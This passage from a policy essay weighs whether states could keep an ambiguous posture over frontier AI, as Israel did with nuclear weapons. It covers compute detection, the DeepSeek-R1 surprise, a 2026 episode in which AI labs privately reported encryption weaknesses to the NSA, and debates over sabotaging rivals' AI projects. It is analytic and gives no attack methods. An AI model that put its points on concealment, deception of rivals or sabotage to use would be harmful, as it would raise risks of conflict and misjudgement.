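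These uncertainties multiply. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents might devote between 20 and 80 per cent of them to training, using methods anywhere from a year behind the best public ones to a year ahead. If methods improve threefold a year, its training capacity is equivalent to between about 6,700 chips (100,000 × 0.2 ÷ 3) and 240,000 chips (100,000 × 0.8 × 3) using the best public methods. The upper figure is 36 times the lower, even though the number of chips is known exactly. Improvement at that rate would take more than three years to make up the difference. For Dimona, the ceiling and the accepted figure differ by a factor of about two.

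Chip counts are less useful because developers can improve their methods without large clusters. Barnett, whose study Scher cites, found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the 36 pretraining innovations he listed from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of one H100's capacity. Nine of the 36 took negligible computation because their inventors had found faster ways to do the same calculations and didn't need to train a full model to check the result.

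Barnett's figures probably understate the hardware needed to develop new ideas. He counted only the experiments in published papers, so he missed failed attempts and most of the later work needed to prove an idea at full scale. He also had no data from closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The hardware used to develop new ideas was roughly doubling each year, and on that trend the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, still only a tenth of the capacity at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

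Large clusters remain important because, as Scher points out, some of the most valuable innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer has to test them at scale. A country with a few thousand chips is therefore unlikely to lead the world for long, and a rival that sees no large data centres there has good reason to discount rumours of a superior model. Physical evidence is less useful for ranking countries that all have large data centres.

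### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had first shown o1 four months earlier. The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and many Americans had assumed that Chinese developers were much further behind. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips.

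Much of the shock came from newspaper reports that R1 had cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek had published this figure in December 2024 for V3, the model from which it made R1. Training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $2 each, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

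In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed how much computing it had used to turn V3 into R1. The work took about 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, worth $294,000. That was only 5 per cent of the computing V3 had needed, and the 512 chips could finish it in 12 days. DeepSeek also acknowledged using older A100 chips in preparatory work.

The company had far more hardware than these training runs used. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek did not confirm the estimate. If it is roughly right, a well-equipped laboratory built R1, and the popular story that DeepSeek had matched Silicon Valley on a tiny budget was wrong.

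OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but accepted that the web pages in its training data might include text generated by OpenAI's models. To the extent that R1 learned from American models, some of the computing behind it took place in American data centres, and a count of chips in China would miss it.

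An analyst who knew about the 50,000 chips could have identified DeepSeek as a serious competitor but could not have predicted R1 from them. The chips used for V3 needed only about two megawatts and those used for R1 about half a megawatt, well below the size at which satellite detection is reliable. Even an analyst who knew both figures could not have told from them how well the training worked. People who followed DeepSeek's methods had better warning. That January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that V3's cost was about what one would expect from the steady fall in training costs. Amodei was a competitor who wanted tighter chip controls, but analysts could also read DeepSeek's technical report, which had been public for weeks before the markets reacted.

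### What physical evidence exposes

Physical evidence reveals more about the size of a state's AI effort than about the other four things it might conceal. A government that owns millions of chips can't plausibly claim to have a minor programme, and rivals can follow the programme's growth as the government builds more data centres. The size of the effort would be harder to hide than the number of Israel's warheads, which are small and need little power.

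The same evidence only partly reveals whether a project exists. Dimona was suspicious because Israel had no declared need for a reactor of that kind. But data centres have many ordinary uses, and Epoch AI notes that developers may experiment on, train and deploy models at the same site. A satellite analyst who finds a data centre learns that the country can undertake a large AI project, but not whether a secret one is under way there. The analyst learns even less about the methods used inside or the uses of the finished model, which can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

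Capability also stays uncertain, which could suit a state seeking opacity, since capability is what it would most want to leave unconfirmed. Dimona helped to convince foreign governments that Israel had the bomb, and very large data centres could persuade rivals that a country's hidden models were powerful without any official having to say so. But the state would have little control over how powerful rivals imagined those models to be. Even with photographs of Dimona, Herter expected its first 90 kilograms of plutonium about eight years too early.

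## The encryption weaknesses of 2026: a secret held for months

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use. The companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately for months. Counting chips or photographing data centres could not have revealed it, because finding a mathematical flaw leaves no trace outside the building.

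### From private reports to a public warning

Websites, banks and messaging services depend on public-key cryptography, the technique that GCHQ discovered in secret. Most of them use RSA, the method the MIT team published in 1977, or elliptic-curve cryptography, a later method with shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations very quickly, could break both. Nobody has built one that large, but governments and companies have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

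Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some older cryptography while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The secret lasted about two to five months, depending on when in the summer the talks began. The companies have not disclosed when they found the weaknesses, and they may have found some after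 the talks started.

The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been holding back since October, Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied.

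The first leak came on 30 November, when The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Two days later the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). On 3 December the Financial Times identified the two companies' private findings as the cause, and the companies confirmed it two days later.

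### What officials left out

The NSA (2026) called the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a second statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not establish how the two statements were related, according to *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of its reporting.

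Suppose a ministry needs four years to replace its encryption, and each message it sends has to stay secret for ten. The last message sent under the old cipher then has to withstand every attack that anyone invents in the next 14 years. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today could still expose that message. An online shop whose customers' data goes out of date in months faces much less risk.

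British officials were more direct. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said there had been a new and valid discovery, but that it posed no immediate threat. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that the NSA had briefed the centre. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a short statement late on 3 December that named no affected algorithm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement seemed to address only research Anthropic had already published.

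That research added to the confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had released four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. They described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer nobody has. Some early reports, such as *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), linked the NSA's warning to these papers. Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the papers.

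Outsiders also looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency told operators to find and remove several widely used methods, without saying that anyone had weakened them, and suggested larger versions of RSA as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptographic library, concluded that the problem probably lay in 256-bit elliptic curves and that exploiting it would not require a quantum computer. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects his analysis and other early reactions. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that P-256, one of these curves, was "broken", though he warned that cryptographers use the word in a special sense. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed that the government had briefed his company and advised people to assume that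 both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

| Question | Disclosed by 5 December | Withheld | Inferred or reported by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the discoveries? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | The researchers and models involved | The Financial Times named both companies on 3 December |
| Which cryptography is weak? | Some of what is in use, but none of NIST's post-quantum standards | The algorithms | Probably 256-bit elliptic curves; perhaps RSA |
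| How does an attack work? | The weaknesses are in the mathematics | The methods | It needs no quantum computer |
| When did they find it? | "In recent months" | The exact timeline | Private talks had begun by the summer |
| How serious is it? | A significant threat, but not an immediate and widespread one | The computing power an attack would need | The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough of it |
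| Did research stop? | Both companies restricted their models' help with new attacks | The NSA's request for a pause | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused |

The guesses about elliptic curves are plausible but unconfirmed. The NSA had reason to discourage the methods on its removal list anyway, because none is currently approved for national security systems. But Google's response fits the guesses. *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites, if they rely on P-256.

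### Why it held for months

The people who knew had good reasons to keep quiet. Computer security researchers are used to keeping a flaw secret until the people it affects can protect themselves, and a company that announced it might soon break the internet's encryption would have frightened its customers. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who knew had promised secrecy. If they broke that promise, they risked losing access to information about the most significant event in their field during their careers.

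The government could also press for much of the necessary repair without mentioning AI, because the threat from quantum computers was real. In June President Trump had signed an executive order to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. On 30 September, when the private talks were already under way, the NSA (2026) announced further measures and cited the quantum threat as the reason.

The request for a pause probably made the secret harder to keep. A company can limit knowledge of a weakness to a few people, but it has to tell many more to stay away from the subject, and they can guess why. The first leak was about such an instruction. That leak may have hastened the NSA's warning, but the agency was probably already preparing the seven pages of guidance it published with the warning. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

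### Why it could not last

Two companies had found weaknesses separately and Google was not far behind, so others could probably find them too. "American labs are not the only research labs," Anthropic and OpenAI wrote. GCHQ and IBM had kept their cryptographic secrets for years, but few outsiders were then working on the same problems.

Suppose two foreign laboratories reach the necessary level three months after the first discovery, and each then has a 10 per cent chance of finding the weakness in any month. Six months after the discovery, the chance that neither has found it is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. After a year, it is 0.9¹⁸, or 15 per cent. The monthly rate is invented, but even at half that rate the chance after a year would be only about 40 per cent. A foreign laboratory that found the weakness might also keep it secret, in which case Washington could not tell that its lead had ended.

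Silence also endangered the people keeping the secret. American agencies, banks and AI companies used the same cryptography as everyone else, so a foreign state that found the weakness could use it against them. The danger grew with each month that passed without a warning, because customers kept buying devices that check their own software with algorithms that are difficult or impossible to update after sale. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

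The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it might have been tempted to keep secret a weakness that only it had found. The US government has an internal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of a cipher. But these weaknesses were found by private companies, which had customers to protect.

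A vague warning can also do harm. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply in value, and within hours the owners of four wallets untouched for nearly 17 years moved their coins to more secure addresses. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush to replace their encryption without enough testing and cause outages. But a fuller explanation would also help attackers, because it would show them which algorithm to target with an AI model.

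### Reactions in China

The first Chinese reactions came mainly from state media. On 4 December state television told viewers that current encryption remained safe and that Anthropic's lattice papers were no cause for panic. Its report, carried in *AI破解“抗量子密码” 网络安全何以保障* (王, 2026), also quoted a Tsinghua University researcher who thought the papers had exposed a hidden danger in the main American standards. China is choosing new commercial standards of its own, and 119 candidate algorithms had reached public review by September.

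胡 (2026), in *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声* in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, noticed that the NSA had written of "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural. 胡 concluded that American firms had made further breakthroughs beyond those in Anthropic's papers, probably more dangerous ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had just confirmed the main point. A journalist could therefore learn from public wording roughly what an intelligence officer would have wanted to know a month earlier.

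Chinese laboratories are already doing related work. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used a Chinese model to find more than 30 flaws in over ten of the candidate algorithms. This shows that Chinese researchers know how to use AI to find such flaws, but not that the laboratory could find the American companies' weaknesses, because newly proposed algorithms usually contain more mistakes than ones that experts have studied for decades.

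China's foreign ministry had stated its general position a month earlier, after British officials predicted that China would use AI for hacking. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called cyber risks from AI a common challenge and proposed new rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

### The NSA's hidden review and its proposed rules

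VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them down. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that this is "like a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or explain why the review is secret. The claim depends on unnamed sources, but it fits what was already public. In June, the administration's order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend its newest models, and in August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on secret safety measures.

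If VandeHei is right, outsiders who study the release gap may misread it. A company might never sell a model because it is too expensive or unfinished, or because the government blocked the sale. The government would also know far more about unreleased models than it admits, even though private companies built them.

According to Geo News, the NSA has proposed that people in the AI industry need American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and is considering a requirement that it see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not.

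One of Reuters' sources said the reported pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to cryptography, and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause would have used up almost two thirds of that lead. The proposed clearances could also exclude foreign experts at American companies, and some cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

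### Measured against Israel's conditions

Of the six conditions behind Israel's silence, the episode clearly met only one, and only for a while.

Everyone recognised testing or declaring a bomb as a line, and Israel could avoid crossing it. Code-breaking has a less clear line, because a cipher can weaken by degrees before a state can read it in practice. In an invented example, the best known attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and an AI model finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers might call the cipher broken, yet a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a later model reduced the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would need two weeks. Nobody outside the secret knows how severe the real weaknesses are.

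Visible restraint was missing too. The companies may have stopped their research, but the public learned of the pause only through leaks, and no foreign government can check whether the pause is still in effect. Anyone can test whether a commercial model refuses to help with code-breaking, but that doesn't show how a company uses its internal models.

Other governments believed Israel had the bomb without official proof. In the case of the 2026 encryption weaknesses, few outsiders suspected much before late November, although there were rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. After 2 December, they had official confirmation.

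The secret was also shared too widely. Several companies and government agencies knew part of it, and an executive such as Prince could confirm that it existed with more authority than Vanunu had.

For a time, the episode met the condition that outsiders who could expose the secret prefer not to. Cryptographers and executives whom the companies or the government had briefed kept quiet, as Washington did about Israel's nuclear weapons, but reporters had no reason to stay silent.

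Finally, a hidden bomb keeps its value, while a hidden encryption weakness is useful to a code-breaker only until the targets change their encryption or someone else finds it. Until then, the weakness also threatens the state that holds it, whereas Israel's bombs never made its own cities easier to attack.

### Disclosure, secrecy or opacity

Software companies have long practised coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it in private, gives them time and then makes it public. Anthropic and OpenAI followed the main steps. They reported the weaknesses, helped decide what to disclose and urged users to adopt replacements that already existed. Withholding the method while people change their systems is normal. The companies departed from usual practice mainly by setting no date for publishing the details and by partnering with a government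 agency that also breaks codes.

The case for ordinary secrecy begins with the NSA, which asked for a halt to research, gave quantum computers as its public reason in September and now wants to see future discoveries first. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency already knew of the weaknesses and had been exploiting them. It knew about differential cryptanalysis long before academics did, but there is no public evidence that it knew of these weaknesses early or exploited them. Whitehouse called the discovery new, though a British official would be unlikely to reveal an older American secret.

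One could also argue for opacity. Foreign governments now know that American companies have unreleased models that can find such weaknesses, but not how capable the models are. That could make those governments more cautious, and the joint government statement did stress American leadership in AI. The NSA has also never disclosed which ciphers it can read, and other governments probably assume that it can read more than it admits.

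The companies' and the government's handling of these weaknesses is best described as coordinated disclosure, with ordinary secrecy in the months before the warning. The hidden review of models is also ordinary secrecy. The episode was not opacity, because the government confirmed the discoveries and urged people to abandon the weak encryption. Once a system stops using that encryption, the United States can no longer hope to read it with these methods.

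## Whether a state could keep a stable ambiguous AI posture

The people who knew about the encryption weaknesses needed to keep quiet for a few months, but a government that copied Israel would have to keep quiet for many years, and it would want its silence to make it safer. An ambiguous posture can therefore be stable in two senses. It is durable if rivals go for years without official proof of what the state has. It is peaceful if it doesn't provoke them to attack the state's AI projects or speed up their own. Israel's silence has been very durable but less clearly peaceful, since other governments in the region sought nuclear weapons anyway.

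A posture can pass one test and fail the other. A perfectly hidden project provokes nobody until someone finds it. A government that published everything might calm its rivals, but it would have no ambiguity left. The four postures below run from the most ambitious to the least. No state has kept up any of them for long with frontier AI, so the assessments are judgements.

### Hiding the whole project

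Suppose a government installs 100,000 H100-equivalents on a military base, assigns 2,000 people to the work and never mentions it. The chips alone would cost $3 billion, assuming $30,000 each, and the site would draw about 100 megawatts.

An ambiguous AI posture meets at most two of the conditions that let Israel stay silent about its nuclear weapons. The secret has one owner, and the model is useful while hidden. But no outsider believes the capability exists, so it doesn't deter anyone.

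Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, judge that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, would probably be too large for a state to keep secret. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They consider sites of this size difficult to conceal but can't rule out that a state could do it. To detect such projects, Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking spending on chips, raw materials and data-centre parts, as well as the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute. For governments that had agreed to ban such projects, Scher also proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project and catch the researchers who accept, and lie-detector tests for officials likely to know of one.

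Katzke and Futerman's judgement seems right for a country with few data centres. It is less convincing for the United States or China, either of which could run a secret project in part of a commercial site. Neither the building nor the electricity bill would then look unusual. The project's weak point would be its staff, who would probably not all keep quiet for five years.

A state might keep a frontier AI project hidden for a few years. If a rival then discovered it, the result would be more dangerous than if the state had declared the project, because the rival would learn all at once that the project was powerful and that the state had concealed it.

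### Admitting the project but not the lead

A government could announce a national AI laboratory, let satellites photograph it and say only that its models are "among the best in the world". The country's companies would keep selling weaker models, and the laboratory would publish no benchmark scores. Foreign analysts might put the laboratory's lead over public models anywhere from zero to 20 points on Epoch's index.

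This case comes closest to Israel's nuclear posture. Rivals can see the chips, so they have good reason to believe the capability exists, but they have no official proof of its extent. The government could also restrict the test results to a few hundred people in one institution. However, there is no clear threshold for it to stay below, and outsiders can't verify its restraint. Its lead also shrinks unless the laboratory keeps improving its models.

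A threat of sabotage gives even strong laboratories a reason to keep quiet, so observers need not take a laboratory's silence as weakness. A rich state could therefore probably maintain an ambiguous posture for several years, as long as some weaker laboratories also stayed silent.

An ambiguous AI posture is much less likely to be peaceful. Foreign defence planners have to estimate the state's lead, and cautious ones will estimate high. If the true lead is 5 points and they plan for 20, they will race against a model that doesn't exist. The government could try to calm them by publishing its scores, but these would prove a lead of at least 5 points without ruling out a larger one. South Africa had a similar difficulty in 1993, when it had to persuade the world that it was hiding no more uranium, but it could at least open its plants and records to inspectors.

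### Refusing to discuss one capability

Suppose a government publishes its models' results in mathematics, medicine and programming but refuses to answer any question about cyberattacks. It adopts this rule before it has anything remarkable to hide, so the refusal reveals nothing.

Rivals will believe the capability exists, because a model that programs well can probably find flaws in programs. Intelligence agencies already have a strong custom of silence about such things. Foreign agencies rarely want a public discussion either, since they have secrets of their own. The more ambitious postures don't give outsiders such a reason to leave the subject alone.

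A state could probably keep up a policy of ambiguity for decades, even though individual secrets will still come out, some perhaps within months. A government that knows of a serious weakness may have to warn its own citizens, as the United States did over encryption in December 2026. It can give such a warning and still refuse to discuss its capabilities in general. After the encryption warning, the NSA still said nothing about which foreign ciphers it could read.

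Whether an ambiguous AI posture stays peaceful depends on how the state uses the capability. Governments have long tolerated spying by rivals, but they would be much less likely to tolerate an attack that cut off a city's electricity. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain unidentified. A state that never discusses its cyber capability may therefore be tempted to use it.

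### Refusing to discuss military use

The United States has already tried the least ambitious posture, which is declining to say whether it used AI in a particular operation. In January 2026, American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. About six weeks later, journalists reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying, "We cannot comment on whether Claude, or any other AI model, was used". The answer covered every operation, "classified or otherwise", so Anthropic could have given it whether or not the report was true. The Defense Department declined to comment, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

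Here the model was a commercial product that anyone could test, and the only secret was how the military had used it. That secret kept its value after the first reports, because a foreign army that knew Claude had been used still didn't know whether it was for sorting documents or for helping to choose targets.

The main weakness was that the Pentagon shared control of Claude with Anthropic. It obtained the model through one of Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic's rules prohibited using it to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. The company was then negotiating its terms with the Pentagon, which wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose. When a supplier and its customer disagree about how a product may be used, people on both sides have reasons to talk to journalists.

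This is probably the most stable of the four postures. Journalists may learn within weeks that the military used a model, but officials can withhold the details for years. No rival has to change its plans, because rivals can't learn much from the news about who is ahead. It also achieves the least of the four. Like the US Navy's silence about its ships, it protects operations and avoids political trouble but adds almost nothing to deterrence.

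### Whether rivals can see a bid for dominance

Hiding a project or a lead would matter most if the AI could give its owner power over every other state. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would not let a state gain that power. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, fire missiles at its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and argue that the threat of sabotage would deter states from making such a bid.

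Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres produce too much heat to move underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money that its competitors would spend on better models.

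In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three steps and estimates the odds of each, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps hold. They also imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks that serious, and a 17 per cent chance that such attacks happen and the United States carries on anyway.

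These are one researcher's guesses, but a government that took them seriously would have a strong reason to conceal its progress. Delaney notes that if the US government expected to be attacked and then to give in, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. The threat of sabotage therefore encourages concealment, which would make the threat ineffective.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's progress for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to observe, but new algorithms, network designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for this reason. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to recognise it in time. They would have to watch many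 laboratories, each with several sites, and Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. A spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so each side would respond to espionage with more secrecy.

Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. In a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and attacks because it concludes that China is racing for superintelligence, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. In a missed alarm, American agencies overlook a powerful new network design and China reaches superintelligence first. He adds that a state might spread false information to appear weaker than it is. This would be a rational way to avoid sabotage, but it would make both mistakes more likely.

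Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They propose to reduce the danger through talks about red lines, ways to verify what rivals are doing, and sabotage that starts small and escalates only if the other side ignores it. They argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The line they propose for AI is fully automated research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

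They are right that the mistakes Arnold describes could happen without MAIM. But a government that has prepared to sabotage its rival can act on a false alarm much faster than one that hasn't. And the ambiguity they defend is about what would trigger an attack, whereas Arnold is worried about not knowing what the other side has. Drivers may slow down for a vaguely defined speed limit if the police can measure their speed, but otherwise some drivers will speed and the police will stop others who did nothing wrong.

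Automated research is also a hard threshold to monitor, since developers are approaching it gradually. Delaney points out that a state could enlarge its data centres and training runs in steps too small to justify an attack. He also mentions the usual answer, that Russia is more cautious with its drones and jets because it doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot one down. The comparison has a weakness, because progress toward automated research is harder to detect than a jet on radar.

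A state that wants to hide its lead is at risk whichever side of the dispute is right. Rivals will notice the project and sabotage it if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right. If Arnold is right, the project may escape notice, but frightened rivals could attack on a guess and might hit a state that has no such project.

Other critics doubt that rivals would attack at all. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify a war. He says most reports suggest that Chinese officials see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably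 won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when their capabilities are probably only months apart.

If these critics are right, a state with a hidden lead has less reason to fear a missile attack. Its rivals would still have to guess the size of that lead, and would probably develop AI faster in case it was large.

### When doubt leads to attack

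Baliga and Sjöström showed how doubt can protect a state from an attacker looking for weakness. But doubt may provoke a rival who fears the state's growing strength. Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain in *Known Unknowns* how this can lead to war.

Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power result from a state's decision to build up its military. If a rival can see that decision, its threat of war deters the build-up and peace holds. If it can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength when it is too late for the rival to stop it. The rival knows this, so it may start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later, without conclusive evidence of a build-up. Their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Many scholars had held that a large, rapid shift in power is enough to cause a preventive war, but they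 usually imagined a shift caused by economic growth that no government had specially chosen.

An invented example shows how much a rival would need to see before it felt safe. Suppose it would lose 100 if a secret AI project succeeded and 10 by sabotaging the project, and that sabotage always works. It then attacks whenever it thinks the chance that the project exists is above 10 per cent. It starts with an estimate of 30 per cent, and its spies search and find nothing. If they would find a real project with probability *s*, the chance that one exists has fallen to

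0.3(1 − *s*) / (0.3(1 − *s*) + 0.7)

The remaining chance of a secret project is below 10 per cent only if *s*, the share of such projects the spies would find, is above about 74 per cent. If they would find only half, the remaining chance is 18 per cent and the rival attacks. In more than four out of five such attacks, the target will have no secret project.

If the rival's loss from carrying out sabotage fell from 10 to 2, perhaps because it could use a cyberattack that nobody would trace, it would attack whenever it put the chance of a real project above 2 per cent. It would then hold back only if its spies could find more than 95 per cent of real projects. Debs and Monteiro find more generally that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that aren't arming. Hendrycks and Khoja count the ease of sabotage among the foundations of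 MAIM, but it also increases the danger to innocent states when rivals have poor intelligence.

The United States was far stronger than Iraq and had little reason to fear Iraqi retaliation on its own territory. China and the United States can each threaten the other with nuclear weapons, which makes an open attack very dangerous for the attacker. If that harm were 50 in the example, the rival would have reason to attack only if it thought a project more likely than not to exist. The argument therefore applies best to covert sabotage, which a government might hope to carry out without starting a war.

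Of the four postures, only hiding a whole project and hiding a lead create this fear. A government that won't discuss how its army used a commercial model is not concealing a future shift in power, so its rivals gain little by striking early.

### Who could play America's part

Israel's bargain depended on the United States, which knew its secret, could have forced it into the open and preferred not to. The United States could also protect Israel from some of the consequences. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can't rely on anyone similar, because each is the government best able to expose the other's secret AI projects.

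A rival can help keep a secret. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American ones while Moscow denied taking part. Washington knew but kept quiet because it feared the American public would demand a wider war. In 1969 American officials likewise thought Moscow might prefer not to know about Israel's bomb. In both cases silence spared a government from having to respond in public. But a government that fears losing an AI race can respond without public pressure, by quietly buying more chips, recruiting more spies and preparing sabotage.

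Private companies also make such discretion harder. Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate what advanced AI could do for its military while a nervous rival is behind. He concedes that Washington has little influence over this, because companies attract investment by exaggerating.

Allies of the leading AI states could keep those states' secrets but couldn't protect the leaders from each other. An American ally with its own secret laboratory would have a better chance of finding a protector. The United States could sell it chips, learn what it was doing and decline to comment, much as it did with Israel. But the ally would depend on American hardware and would be unlikely to stay ahead of American companies for long. China might also regard the laboratory as American. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of Chinese military researchers' reactions to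 AlphaGo, the program from Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind that surpassed the best human Go players. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Washington and Beijing could instead try to strike a bargain without a patron, in which each tolerated the other's silence as long as neither crossed an agreed line. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that its civilian and military forms are so similar, and so closely mixed, that inspectors could verify an agreement only by seeing a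 country's economic and military secrets.

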